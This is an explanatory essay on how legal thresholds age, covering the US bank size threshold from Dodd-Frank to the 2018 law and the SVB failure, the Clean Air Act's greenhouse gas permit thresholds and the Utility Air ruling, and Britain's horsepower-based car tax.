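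Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress had never meant to label every bank above $50 billion as too big to fail, and the Act did not describe them that way. Congress had told the Fed to adjust its standards to each bank, so that a $50 billion bank would face lighter duties than a $2 trillion one. Crossing the threshold therefore matters less than critics suggest, because most of the burden comes later. Brown agreed that the failure of one traditional regional bank would not threaten the system, but he said several similar banks could fail together, as they had in 2008. A test that judges each bank by itself tends to miss that danger.

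Few people in this dispute were no-law opponents. The Congressional Research Service described three bills, each of which would have kept stricter rules for some banks:

- The Financial CHOICE Act would have let a bank leave the stricter regime if it maintained a leverage ratio of 10%, meaning, roughly, that its owners' capital was at least a tenth of its assets.
- The Systemic Risk Designation Improvement Act would have covered the most important global banks automatically and left regulators to designate others case by case.
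- The bill that became the 2018 law would have raised the dollar threshold.

Case-by-case designation would address Shelby's objection about incentives, because a bank could become safer and then argue that it should no longer be designated. The drawback is that banks could sue. When regulators designated nonbank firms individually, the insurer MetLife sued and won, and the Congressional Research Service warned that banks might do the same.

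Deborah Lucas, a finance professor at MIT, told the committee that regulators could raise the threshold substantially without adding much systemic risk. Different methods of measuring that risk all identified the same eight banks, the smallest of which, State Street, had about $280 billion in assets. She also wanted regulators to use several measures, but acknowledged that this would be hard. Someone would have to decide how much weight to give each measure, and there was little evidence about which ones predict trouble. Because crises are rare, a scoring method can go a long time without a proper test.

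DeYoung came closest to arguing for no special rule for midsize banks. He thought regulators should make sure that a badly run bank can fail without hurting others, rather than try to prevent its failure, and that extra supervision may only keep a bad bank in business. He cited Washington Mutual, which had over $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008. The government wound it up without financial support and, he said, without systemic consequences.

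### What the defenders conceded

The threshold's defenders had already conceded some of its flaws. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor then in charge of bank supervision, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be a better threshold. In March 2015 he told the Senate committee that stress-testing banks near the bottom of the range brought the Fed relatively modest benefits but was a considerable burden for a bank with $60 billion or $70 billion in assets. In July the Fed's chair, Janet Yellen, supported giving the Fed some flexibility over which banks to include.

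Barney Frank, the former congressman whose name is on the Act, said in 2016 that setting the threshold at $50 billion had been a mistake. His view carried weight because he had helped write the law, but he was no longer disinterested. He sat on the board of Signature Bank, which was growing towards $50 billion at the time and failed in March 2023.

These concessions made $50 billion difficult to defend, since the regulators who had to enforce it did not think it was right. But the concessions were much narrower than the change that followed. Tarullo's $100 billion threshold would have released five of the 38 banks on the 2017 list. Congress also ended automatic coverage for most of the next 21, and Tarullo's remarks about banks with $60 billion or $70 billion offered little support for that.

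Section 165 of Dodd-Frank let the Fed raise the threshold for certain duties without a new law if the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the council of regulators that designates nonbanks, recommended it. The power covered living wills, limits on exposure to a single counterparty, public disclosures, limits on short-term debt and a special form of capital that would absorb losses in a crisis. It did not cover stress tests, the duty that Tarullo had singled out, or the main capital and liquidity rules. The Fed had not used this power before Congress acted. A broader power might have let regulators raise the threshold to $100 billion on their own evidence, and that modest correction would have weakened the case for a larger one.

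### Banks that stayed below the line

Some banks limited their growth to stay under the threshold. New York Community Bancorp ended both 2016 and 2017 with about $49 billion in assets, and told investors that it was managing its size to remain below $50 billion. Zions, which had $65 billion in June 2017, escaped the threshold's requirements by merging its holding company into its bank in 2018, after the Council agreed that it was not systemically important.

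In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used this behaviour to estimate what the rules cost. They compared the actual distribution of bank sizes with a model of what it would be if no bank were avoiding the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. An excess of banks just below a threshold indicates how much profit they will give up to avoid crossing it. The estimated costs were substantial, but significantly lower than those the banks reported.

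That is useful evidence against taking the industry's figures at face value. The method may still understate the total loss, because a threshold can also hold back firms far from it, as the Finnish payroll tax did. It also doesn't measure the public benefit when stricter standards make a bank safer.

### Two hundred and fifty billion, with discretion below

The Senate passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act by 67 votes to 31 in March 2018, and it became law in May. As the Federal Register (2026) records, the act raised the threshold in section 165 to $250 billion and let the Fed apply the stricter standards to banks with $100 billion or more. The Fed could do so to protect financial stability or the bank's own soundness. The most important global banks remained covered whatever their size, so State Street was still subject to the standards.

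In effect, Congress combined an automatic threshold with Fed discretion. A bank with $200 billion in assets fell below the threshold, but the Fed could still apply the rules to it without new legislation. How much protection this gave depended on how willing the Fed was to use that power.

The Fed's 2019 rules sorted banks above $100 billion into four categories, which American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* summarizes. Category I contains the eight most important global banks. Categories II and III start at $700 billion and $250 billion, but a smaller bank can enter them if, for example, it does enough cross-border business or relies heavily on short-term wholesale funding. The remaining banks between $100 billion and $250 billion fall into Category IV, which generally has the lightest rules. These categories went some way towards the multi-factor test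 that Shelby's witnesses had wanted.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. In 2015, when it had around $40 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate committee to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his did not present systemic risks. SVB's assets passed $50 billion at the end of 2017, then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later.

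Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the limit for federal insurance, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. By the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank that day. Two days later the government invoked an emergency exception to protect every depositor at SVB and Signature Bank. It had not needed to do so when Washington Mutual, a considerably larger bank, failed.

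The Fed published its own review in April 2023. Michael Barr, who had testified at the 2015 hearing as a law professor, led the review as the Fed's vice chair for supervision. It blamed SVB's managers and directors for failing to manage basic risks. It also blamed the Fed's supervisors, who were slow to see how serious the problems were and did not force the bank to fix those they had found. SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The review also blamed the 2019 rules and a change in supervisory policy that, in its account, made examiners less assertive.

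The review's figures give some support to the view that deregulation contributed. Under the pre-2019 rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of its required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short by February 2023. It would also have faced the stricter standards soon after it passed $50 billion. Instead it reached Category IV only in 2021, and because of the transition periods the Fed would not have stress-tested it until 2024.

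There are good reasons to doubt that the old threshold would have saved SVB. The Fed's main stress scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, so it would not have exposed the bank's main weakness. Liquidity rules require banks to prepare for a month of withdrawals, and no ordinary buffer could have covered what depositors demanded in two days. But a liquidity shortfall under those rules in December might have forced SVB to raise money before its customers panicked.

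Jeremy Newell argued instead, in testimony to a House subcommittee in 2023, that modern supervision concentrates on a bank's policies and procedures and neglects its financial condition. The 31 warnings are compatible with both his view and the Fed's, because they show that examiners were busy but not that they were pressing hard on the right problem. If Newell is right, applying the same supervision to more banks would have achieved little.

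The 2018 threshold alone cannot explain SVB's lighter treatment, because Congress had left the Fed discretion to impose stricter standards on a bank of that size. But the old law would have applied many of those standards automatically, without an official having to notice the danger in time. DeYoung's argument also looks weaker after 2023. He had assumed that regulators could safely let a midsize bank fail, but they were unwilling to try that with SVB's uninsured depositors.

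The other two large failures that spring, Signature and First Republic, are weaker evidence about the threshold. Neither bank had a holding company, so they fell outside section 165's legal definition of a covered firm, whether the threshold was $50 billion or $250 billion.

### Adjusting the Fed's numbers to the economy

After SVB's collapse, regulators proposed tougher capital rules for all banks above $100 billion. They never finalized those rules, and in March 2026 they proposed lowering capital requirements. The Fed's thresholds may also rise. According to Banking Dive, Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, suggested in January 2026 that they be indexed to nominal GDP, which reflects inflation and economic growth. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, had already indexed some of its thresholds to inflation.

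The trade publication Risk.net calculated the effect in *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. A 41.8% increase would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion and the $250 billion threshold to about $355 billion. Five banks would leave Category III. Flagstar, which once kept itself just below $50 billion as New York Community Bancorp, would again fall below the large-bank threshold.

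Indexing the thresholds this way keeps them in line with economic growth, which makes sense if the damage from a bank's failure is proportional to the bank's size relative to the economy. It cannot correct a threshold that was wrong when Congress or the Fed set it. A bank with SVB's $209 billion in assets would still fall between the adjusted lower and upper thresholds, where its treatment depends on the Fed's discretion.

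Legislators have pursued the same idea. BillTrack50's *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act of 2025* summarizes a bill that would raise some $100 billion limits by half and some $250 billion limits to $370 billion, then adjust them automatically. In July, the House Rules Committee (2026) issued the text of a larger banking bill that includes a section with the same name. Bowman told Congress in June that regulators were working on their own proposal and hoped to issue it soon (Risk.net, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*).

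### The Comptroller's $700 billion

A separate $50 billion threshold survived the 2018 law. It determines which banks must meet the "heightened standards" for governance that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted in 2014. Banks above the threshold need a written framework for managing risk, a statement of how much risk they will accept, independent risk managers and auditors, and at least two independent directors. The OCC set this threshold itself, so it can also change it.

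In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the $50 billion threshold to $700 billion. The change would reduce the number of covered institutions from 38 to eight or, counting affiliated banks together, from 31 banking groups to five. The OCC first considered $500 billion but chose $700 billion to match a recent rule on bank capital. That reason is administrative convenience, and it has little to do with how risky a bank with $600 billion is.

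The OCC argued mostly against the duties themselves, calling the standards extremely prescriptive and saying that they pulled directors and examiners away from real financial risks. If that is true, the duties are also wasteful at the eight institutions that would still have to perform them. The OCC evidently saw this, because it asked the public whether it should rescind the standards altogether. It estimated the record-keeping burden at 3,776 hours per bank, or roughly two employees' work for a year. That is a tiny expense for a bank with more than $50 billion in assets, although the figure leaves out much of the time that directors spend on compliance.

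Under the proposal, the OCC could still designate a smaller bank whose operations are highly complex or unusually risky. The OCC repeated its earlier promise to use that power only in "extraordinary circumstances". A power that the agency expects almost never to use does little about risky banks that fall below the threshold, particularly when a bank can triple in size in two years.

Banking groups disagreed about the proposed increase to $700 billion. The American Bankers Association supported it but preferred to have no heightened standards at all, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges OCC to rescind heightened supervisory standards threshold* (2026). That preference amounted to a call for no law on this point, though general safety rules would still apply to the association's members. The Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents smaller banks, wanted a $100 billion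 threshold and told the OCC that $700 billion went far beyond what was appropriate or safe (ICBA, 2026).

In a May letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, by then the committee's senior Democrat, asked the OCC to withdraw the proposal. She pointed out that the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history had all happened three years earlier, at banks towards the lower end of the range that the OCC wanted to exempt. These failures are strong evidence against the idea that only giant banks are dangerous, but weaker evidence for the heightened standards, because SVB, Signature and First Republic were state-chartered banks outside the OCC's supervision and the standards had never applied to them.

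The OCC also required large banks to plan how they would recover from severe stress. In October 2024 it lowered the asset threshold for this requirement from $250 billion to $100 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC releases final rule on large-bank recovery planning requirements* (2024). Seventeen months later, under a new Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, it abolished the requirement for all banks. Gould said in the OCC's announcement (2026) that such planning did little to help banks survive stress and distracted them from running a sound institution. He objected to the requirement itself, so a different threshold would not have answered his objection.

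The OCC's heightened standards for national banks still use the $50 billion threshold that Congress abandoned in 2018. In *One Year Accomplishments*, a July speech to his staff, Gould (2026) still described the higher threshold as a proposal, and the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026) list no final rule on it through December 4.

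## What happened to tonnage thresholds for greenhouse gases?

Congress eventually replaced its $50 billion bank threshold, but it left the tonnage thresholds in the Clean Air Act unchanged when they proved far too low for greenhouse gases. EPA raised them itself in 2010. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), five U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that the agency had no power to do that.

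### Why 250 tons suits sulfur dioxide but not carbon dioxide

The Clean Air Act has two permit programmes for power plants, factories and other stationary sources of pollution. Under the Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme, a company needs a construction permit before it builds or modifies a major source. A source is major if it could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons if it belongs to one of 28 listed categories. Under Title V, a source that could emit 100 tons a year also needs an operating permit, which lists all the source's duties in one document.

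Construction permits are the more burdensome of the two. The applicant has to analyse how the plant would affect the air and install the "best available control technology" for each regulated pollutant, which officials work out case by case. The permitting authority, usually a state, has to hold a hearing and decide within a year.

Congress used tonnage to pick out large industrial plants, which caused most of the pollution and could afford the permit process. A 1977 Senate report described permits as reasonable for new steel mills but potentially unreasonable for a junior college's heating plant. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, told the Senate that the programme would not cover houses, farms, hospitals or schools. For ordinary pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, the thresholds mostly exclude such places, because a source that emits 250 tons a year is usually a fairly large plant.

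Burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than sulfur dioxide. An ordinary office building or apartment complex can exceed 250 tons, according to Katten's *EPA's Missed Opportunity To Ground Its GHG Tailoring Rule In The Statute* (2012), an article by lawyers who represented industry groups. The thresholds also apply to potential emissions, which regulators generally calculate as if the equipment ran at full capacity for as many hours as the rules permit. A boiler that runs only in cold weather can therefore be counted as emitting much more than it does.

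None of this mattered while greenhouse gases were unregulated. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that they fall within the Act's general definition of an air pollutant. EPA found in 2009 that they endanger public health and welfare, and it then set emission limits for new cars that took effect on January 2, 2011. Because EPA had long applied the permit thresholds to every pollutant it regulated, it concluded that from that day they would apply to greenhouse gases too. It forecast what would happen if the numbers stayed the same:

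| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits, per year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Cost of administering construction permits, per year | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | under 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Cost of administering operating permits, per year | $62 million | $21 billion |

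EPA also expected the newly covered sources to spend $147 billion on operating permits. King (2013) notes in *Changing Climate, Unchanging Act, Improvising Agency, Enabling Court* that running the construction permit programme would have taken 19.7 million hours of work a year instead of about 150,000. Applicants would commonly have waited a decade, with steel mills and schools in the same queue.

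The 250-ton threshold was enormously overinclusive because EPA was applying it to greenhouse gases, which Congress had not had in mind when it chose the number. Drift was not the cause, since a source that emitted 250 tons of sulfur dioxide was still a large one.

### From an absurd number to no permits

EPA and its opponents agreed that requiring permits from millions of small sources would be absurd. EPA concluded that it should raise the tonnage threshold. The industry groups and states that sued argued that Congress could not have meant greenhouse gases to trigger permits at all.

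EPA had supplied much of their evidence. In a 2008 notice, it warned that applying the permit programmes to greenhouse gases would "touch every household in the land" but be "relatively ineffective at reducing greenhouse gas concentrations". Legal Planet's *How Scalia Might Have Ended the Best Hope of Killing EPA's Greenhouse* (2014) describes EPA's position as an "all or nothing" dilemma. If the statutory thresholds were fixed and greenhouse gases counted towards them, EPA had to regulate millions of sources, which nobody wanted, and the alternative seemed to be regulating none.

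But the absurdity showed only that "any air pollutant" and "250 tons" could not both apply literally, not which of the two should yield. It was also no reason to exempt a power plant that already needed a permit for sulfur dioxide, since requiring that plant to control its carbon dioxide as well does not increase the number of permit applicants.

Some challengers accepted this last point. Others wanted no permit requirements for greenhouse gases at all. They argued that the control technology requirement could never apply to these gases, because it would let officials regulate a factory's energy use right down to the "light bulbs in the factory cafeteria".

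### EPA's substitute numbers

EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) kept greenhouse gases in the programmes and raised the thresholds. It measured them in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how much heat it traps, so a ton of methane counted as 21 tons of carbon dioxide. EPA planned to phase in the duties:

- From January 2, 2011, greenhouse gases counted only at "anyway" sources, which needed permits anyway because of their other pollutants. Such a source had to use the best available controls if its project added at least 75,000 tons a year.
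- From July 1, 2011, a source that could emit 100,000 tons a year needed permits because of its greenhouse gases alone. If it already existed, it needed a construction permit only for changes that added at least 75,000 tons.
- Sources below 50,000 tons would stay exempt until at least April 30, 2016.

EPA had first proposed a threshold of 25,000 tons. After receiving more than 400,000 written comments and reassessing the workload, it raised the figure to 100,000 tons. The new thresholds reflected how many permits officials could process rather than the level at which emissions become dangerous. EPA said that a negligible amount might be "well below" 75,000 tons.

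EPA relied on three legal doctrines to justify departing from the statute. The absurd results doctrine lets an agency depart from a law's literal wording when following it would be senseless or would undermine Congress's purpose. Administrative necessity lets an agency depart from requirements that are impossible to administer, but only as far as it must. The one-step-at-a-time doctrine lets an agency carry out a law in stages if it remains on track to carry out the whole law.

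EPA said that each doctrine was enough by itself, but they were hard to reconcile. An agency moving one step at a time needs an end point, which here would be the statutory thresholds of 100 and 250 tons, but the absurd results argument implied that Congress never wanted EPA to reach them. EPA admitted that it could not say how close to those thresholds it would eventually come.

EPA made an "enforceable commitment" to finish another rule by July 1, 2012, study the permit programmes by April 30, 2015, and issue a further rule on smaller sources a year after that. It met the first deadline on June 29, 2012, with a rule that left the thresholds unchanged.

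The higher thresholds did solve the practical problem. *US Supreme Court Holds Large New and Rebuilt Industrial Emitters Must Use*, a statement by the Environmental Defense Fund on the Court's ruling, reports that 166 greenhouse gas permits had been issued since 2011. EPA had forecast 82,000 applications a year under the statutory thresholds. The Environmental Defense Fund is a campaign group that supported the regulations, but the gap is too wide for its sympathies to affect the conclusion.

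The rule also survived its first court challenge, though not on its merits. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act unambiguously required permits for major emitters of greenhouse gases. It then dismissed the challenge to the Tailoring Rule because the rule only relieved the challengers of burdens and so had not injured them. King thinks this dismissal rescued EPA. At the hearing, the judges had sounded sceptical that an agency could change a number in a statute.

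### A three-year exemption

The same court, the D.C. Circuit, examined similar doctrines more closely a year later in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The case concerned "biogenic" carbon dioxide, which comes from sources such as burning wood, fermenting ethanol and rotting waste. Growing plants reabsorb carbon dioxide, so some of these sources may add little to the atmosphere over time. EPA did not know how to account for this, so in July 2011 it exempted biogenic emissions, except at anyway sources, for three years while it studied the science.

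Environmental groups sued, and two of the three judges struck down the exemption. EPA had described its research plans at length but had never said what it thought the Act ultimately required for these sources, so the court could not tell whether the exemption was a step towards compliance. Judge David Tatel asked, "one step towards . . . what?" He added that the case would have been very different if EPA had read the Act as covering only sources that do net harm and had then asked for time to identify them.

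The court rejected EPA's argument of administrative necessity because an agency relying on it must choose the narrowest workable exemption. EPA had rejected a compromise that would have required permits only from sources that made no effort to account for their effect on the carbon cycle. EPA said the compromise might catch some harmless sources, but the court replied that this did not explain why EPA should exempt the harmful ones. Regulation was also not obviously impossible, since EPA had written guidance on controlling biogenic emissions at anyway sources and Massachusetts was already regulating the other sources.

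EPA's lawyers also invoked the absurd results doctrine, but too late, because the agency had not properly relied on it when it made the rule. The absurdity in the Tailoring Rule was also different, since it consisted of an unmanageable workload.

The exemption was meant to last three years, but a plant built during that time would never need a construction permit unless its owner later modified it. One such plant had already been built in Allendale, South Carolina. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the court should give EPA the time it said it needed. Her view of the scientific uncertainty was reasonable, but she gave little weight to the decades that exempt plants would operate.

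Judge Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result and thought none of the doctrines could give EPA a power that Congress had withheld. He also thought the absurdities showed that EPA had misread the permit programme from the start. The Supreme Court adopted much of that reasoning the following year.

### Why EPA could not change the number

Writing for the Court in *Utility Air*, Justice Antonin Scalia accepted EPA's forecast that requiring permits for greenhouse gases at 250 tons would make the programme unrecognizable to the Congress that designed it. He reasoned that EPA should therefore have concluded that greenhouse gases do not trigger permits. The agency could read "any air pollutant" that way, because it had for decades read the phrase to exclude pollutants it did not regulate. But Scalia concluded that EPA could not reinterpret the 250-ton figure, since he found it hard to imagine a less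 ambiguous term than a precise numerical threshold.

Congress wrote the 100- and 250-ton permit thresholds into the Clean Air Act, so EPA could not replace them. By contrast, Congress had told EPA to choose air quality limits like those in *Whitman*. The Act also leaves some permit thresholds open. For example, it does not specify how large an increase in emissions counts as a modification, so EPA may exempt trivial increases. Under Dodd-Frank, the Federal Reserve had at least a limited power to raise the bank threshold for some duties, but Congress had given EPA no similar power over the 100- and 250-ton thresholds.

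EPA could not defend the rule as a decision about enforcement either. Scalia wrote that an agency short of staff "may change its own conduct, but it cannot change the law". The distinction mattered because the Act lets private citizens sue polluters, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day. If EPA had merely declined to pursue small sources, their neighbours could still have sued. To prevent that, the Tailoring Rule had to make those sources' conduct legal, which only Congress could do.

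EPA's promise to revisit the thresholds did not help, because a review clause can keep a threshold up to date without giving the agency authority to set one. To the majority, the promise meant that EPA would spend what Scalia called a "multiyear voyage of discovery" deciding "on an ongoing basis" how many of the country's shops, schools and churches to regulate, without regard to the numbers Congress had prescribed.

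Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, thought EPA could keep the permit requirement and exempt small sources. General words often carry unwritten exceptions. For example, a two-hour parking limit need not apply to a driver trapped by a parade. The majority had found such an exception in "any air pollutant". Breyer would have found it in "any source", so that the programme exempted small emitters of greenhouse gases rather than the gases themselves. He argued that the majority was using the 250-ton threshold, which existed to spare small sources, to exempt large ones.

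Breyer's reading fits the purpose of the threshold better, but it does little to limit the agency's choice of a replacement. EPA had gone from 25,000 tons to 100,000 in less than a year, and the statute would have supported either figure equally well.

### What EPA kept

The Court also ruled for EPA, by seven votes to two, that anyway sources must control their greenhouse gases. The control technology requirement covers "each pollutant subject to regulation" under the Act, which is more specific than "any air pollutant". Applying it to greenhouse gases also brought in no new permit holders. The majority saw this as a moderate increase in what officials could demand of companies they already regulated. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas would have exempted greenhouse gases from this requirement as well.

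The government's lawyer had told the justices that anyway sources produced roughly 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and that the additional sources EPA wanted to regulate under its own thresholds produced another 3%. That leaves about 14% for the small sources EPA had tried to exempt. *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (Leiter, 2015) quotes Scalia's remark from the bench that "EPA is getting almost everything it wanted in this case".

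He was right about the share of emissions covered. The 83% figure overstates what the permits achieved, because a plant needs a construction permit only when somebody builds or modifies it, so existing plants could go on emitting as before. But the same was true under EPA's version.

The ruling left EPA's 75,000-ton threshold in doubt. The agency could exempt a source that already needed a permit for other pollutants from greenhouse gas controls if its greenhouse gas emissions were trivial, but it had not chosen 75,000 tons on that basis. The Court told EPA to justify whatever threshold it used "on proper grounds", which meant showing that emissions below it were too small to matter, but did not reject the 75,000-ton figure. In 2015 EPA set up a process for rescinding permits it had issued to sources covered only because of their greenhouse gases, and began removing the invalid provisions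 from its regulations.

### The reading that industry offered

Before EPA finished the Tailoring Rule, industry lawyers had suggested a way to avoid the problem. Chuck Knauss, who co-wrote the Katten article, raised the idea in an EPA advisory group in October 2009.

Knauss argued that a plant needed a construction permit only if it emitted major amounts of a pollutant whose national air quality standard the local area met. This was known as the situs argument. The permit requirement applies "in any area to which this part applies", meaning areas that meet national air quality standards or have too little data to classify. EPA has such standards for six pollutants, including sulfur dioxide and ozone. Every part of the country meets at least one of them, so EPA read the programme as applying everywhere and to every regulated pollutant.

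Greenhouse gases have no air quality standard, so they could never trigger a construction permit by themselves. But a plant that needed a permit because of its sulfur dioxide would also have to control its greenhouse gases if they exceeded 75,000 tons. According to the Katten article, this approach would have required no additional permits and covered 83% of emissions, compared with 86% under EPA's.

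For greenhouse gases, the situs reading would have given EPA almost exactly the coverage that the Supreme Court settled on four years later, without rewriting the statutory thresholds. But King points out that it would also have shrunk the programme for other pollutants, which the industry lawyers did not mention. A plant emitting large amounts of hydrogen sulfide, which has no national standard, would no longer have needed a construction permit because of those emissions. The Supreme Court avoided this by excluding only pollutants that nobody could sensibly regulate at the statutory thresholds, and it left open whether the situs reading was correct.

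The situs reading would probably not have kept EPA out of court. Environmental groups would have had good reason to challenge it, and they might have won in the D.C. Circuit, which ruled in 2012 that the Act required permits for major emitters of greenhouse gases. Opponents who wanted no greenhouse gas controls would have sued anyway. But EPA would not have had to argue that 250 tons could mean 100,000 tons, which was the argument it was least able to win.

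King suggests that EPA could have accepted the statutory thresholds and moved towards them slowly, using online applications and group permits to reduce the work. This would have avoided rewriting the statute, but the Supreme Court's reasoning makes its success doubtful. The majority noted that faster paperwork would not solve the deeper problem of EPA claiming authority over millions of small sources that Congress had not meant to regulate.

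### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Federal greenhouse gas regulation has since shrunk much further, for reasons that had little to do with thresholds. On February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding and repealed the vehicle limits that depended on it. On September 17 it published a repeal of most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants (Johansson, *GHG Standards Repeal*, 2026). States, environmental groups and health groups have challenged both decisions, and the cases were still before the courts in November (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026).

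The lawsuits concern whether EPA has the authority to regulate these emissions and whether it can abandon its earlier finding. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a separate procedural dispute. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post hostile to the challengers' case, quotes a motion by the challengers that says one of EPA's justifications was that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile". That argument, which recalls EPA's 2008 warning that permits would do little about greenhouse gas concentrations, would apply at any threshold.

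The repeals could also weaken the part of the permit programme that EPA saved in 2014. "Anyway" sources have to control greenhouse gases only because those gases are "subject to regulation" under the Act. If EPA removed every other greenhouse gas standard, it could argue that the duty had lapsed, without changing any tonnage figure.

For ordinary pollutants, the statutory thresholds remain in force, although companies have gained more freedom in how they count emissions. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that lets a company subtract a project's emission cuts from its increases at the first stage of deciding whether it needs a permit. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had used this approach to build two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without such a permit, counting future cuts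 from units it had not yet retired.

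## How long can engine size serve as a legal measure?

The Clean Air Act's tonnage thresholds stopped making sense when EPA applied them to a new pollutant. Engine size usually loses its usefulness as a measure more gradually, because engineers keep changing engines. Governments have used it to set car taxes and emission limits, since anyone can calculate it from the cylinders' dimensions. Britain based its car tax on cylinder width from 1909 until the late 1940s, despite decades of complaints.

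### Britain's horsepower tax

David Lloyd George introduced the tax as Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, with a few broad bands. From January 1921, owners instead paid £1 a year for each unit of horsepower or part of a unit, with a minimum of £6, so each unit was a small threshold. The budget speech in Hansard (1920), the official report of Parliament's debates, said that road users should help pay for the roads, and forecast revenue of £9 million in a full year. Horsepower was a proxy for how much a car wore out the roads and, more loosely, for what its owner could afford.

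Officials calculated this horsepower from a formula and never tested the engine. The Royal Automobile Club (RAC) had devised the formula in 1906 to help buyers compare cars. Anders Clausager, in the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2015), suggests that this appealed to Lloyd George because motorists could hardly object to their own club's method. With *D* as the bore (the diameter of a cylinder in inches) and *N* as the number of cylinders, it was:

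horsepower = *D*² × *N* ÷ 2.5

The Ford Model T had four cylinders with a bore of 3.75 inches. Squaring the bore gives 14.06, multiplying by four gives 56.25, and dividing by 2.5 gives 22.5 horsepower, which was rounded up to 23 to calculate what the owner paid.

The formula leaves out the stroke, the distance the piston travels. This mattered little at first because most engines had similar proportions. In a sample of 69 cars from 1907, the stroke averaged 1.16 times the bore. But displacement, the volume the pistons sweep, depends on both bore and stroke. In cubic inches, it is about 1.96 times the taxable horsepower times the stroke in inches, so a designer who lengthened the stroke by 50% got 50% more displacement for the same tax.

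Suppose Ford had narrowed the Model T's cylinders to 3.25 inches and lengthened the stroke from 4 inches to about 5.3. The displacement would have stayed the same, but the rating would have dropped to 16.9 and the annual tax from £23 to £17.

British manufacturers did much the same. The average ratio of stroke to bore in their cars rose from 1.12 in 1907 to 1.37 in 1911 and 1.52 in 1924. Designers also raised compression and engine speeds. Sir Peter Bennett, an MP whose companies supplied car parts, recalled in Hansard (1947) that engines had gone from about 1,800 revolutions a minute to 3,000. He mentioned engines rated at 11.9 and 9.5 horsepower, which their makers had designed to stay under 12 and 10. The tax itself caused much of the growing gap between taxable horsepower and real power.

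In these long, narrow engines, the piston had to move faster at a given engine speed, which increased wear, and the narrow cylinders left less room for valves. Clausager compared small engines from 1938–39 and found an average stroke-to-bore ratio of 1.56 in 13 British designs and 1.19 in 16 from continental Europe. Britain would have taxed Germany's 1.5-litre Opel Olympia, which had wide cylinders, at 16 horsepower, while it taxed most British cars with engines of that size at 12.

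Historians disagree about whether the tax also made British cars smaller. William Plowden thought the tax was basic to the industry's strategy by 1920, while Roy Church found no basis for the claim that it created the British light car. Fuel costs and modest incomes favoured small cars in Germany and Italy too, so there is a stronger case that the tax distorted the shape of engines than that it determined the size of cars.

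### What the critics wanted instead

The main critics of the 1921 tax wanted a different tax rather than none. Sir William Joynson-Hicks, the MP who chaired the Automobile Association, wanted to tax petrol, because a car that travels further or faster burns more of it. In the 1920 debate recorded in Hansard, he accepted that motorists should pay the full £8 million the government wanted for roads. "We are not trying to get out of our taxation," he said. He complained that a laundry with a 20-horsepower van would pay £20 even if the van spent much of the year in the garage. Viscount Curzon added that the owner of a 40-horsepower car who drove 10,000 miles a year would pay about £9 less under the new tax than under the existing licence and petrol duties.

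Sir Eric Geddes, the Minister of Transport, did not claim that horsepower measured road use well. His main objection to the alternative was that nobody could define motor spirit, the fuel the critics wanted to tax. A large fleet of London buses was running on kerosene and benzol, a fuel made from coal, and steam and electric vehicles used no motor spirit at all. He expected more drivers to switch if petrol alone bore the tax. A tax on the vehicle was also cheap to collect, and the associations of bus, lorry and other commercial operators supported it. (Their vehicles paid by weight or seats, so they had little to lose from the horsepower formula.)

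Geddes had weaker evidence that petrol was already a poor guide to traffic. He pointed out that monthly petrol consumption had barely grown between November and March, although the roads were visibly busier. Another MP replied that those were the winter months. Joynson-Hicks revealed that the government's own committee had first recommended a petrol tax, then changed its mind after Geddes queried the figures. Geddes said the committee had taken no evidence before its first report.

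His own tax had a similar gap. Its formula could not rate electric cars, which have no cylinders, so the schedule in Hansard (1920) charged them the £6 minimum.

### Why the tax lasted

Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Matters in Parliament* recalled that the House of Commons unanimously passed a resolution in favour of a petrol tax in March 1924. Three months later, another committee rejected the idea by seven members to two, with one member writing separately. According to Hansard (1924), the main report "reluctantly" concluded that a petrol duty would inconvenience many people who used the fuel for other purposes, and might not raise reliable revenue at a reasonable cost. The following year, a new minister cited that report as his reason for doing nothing (Hansard (1925)).

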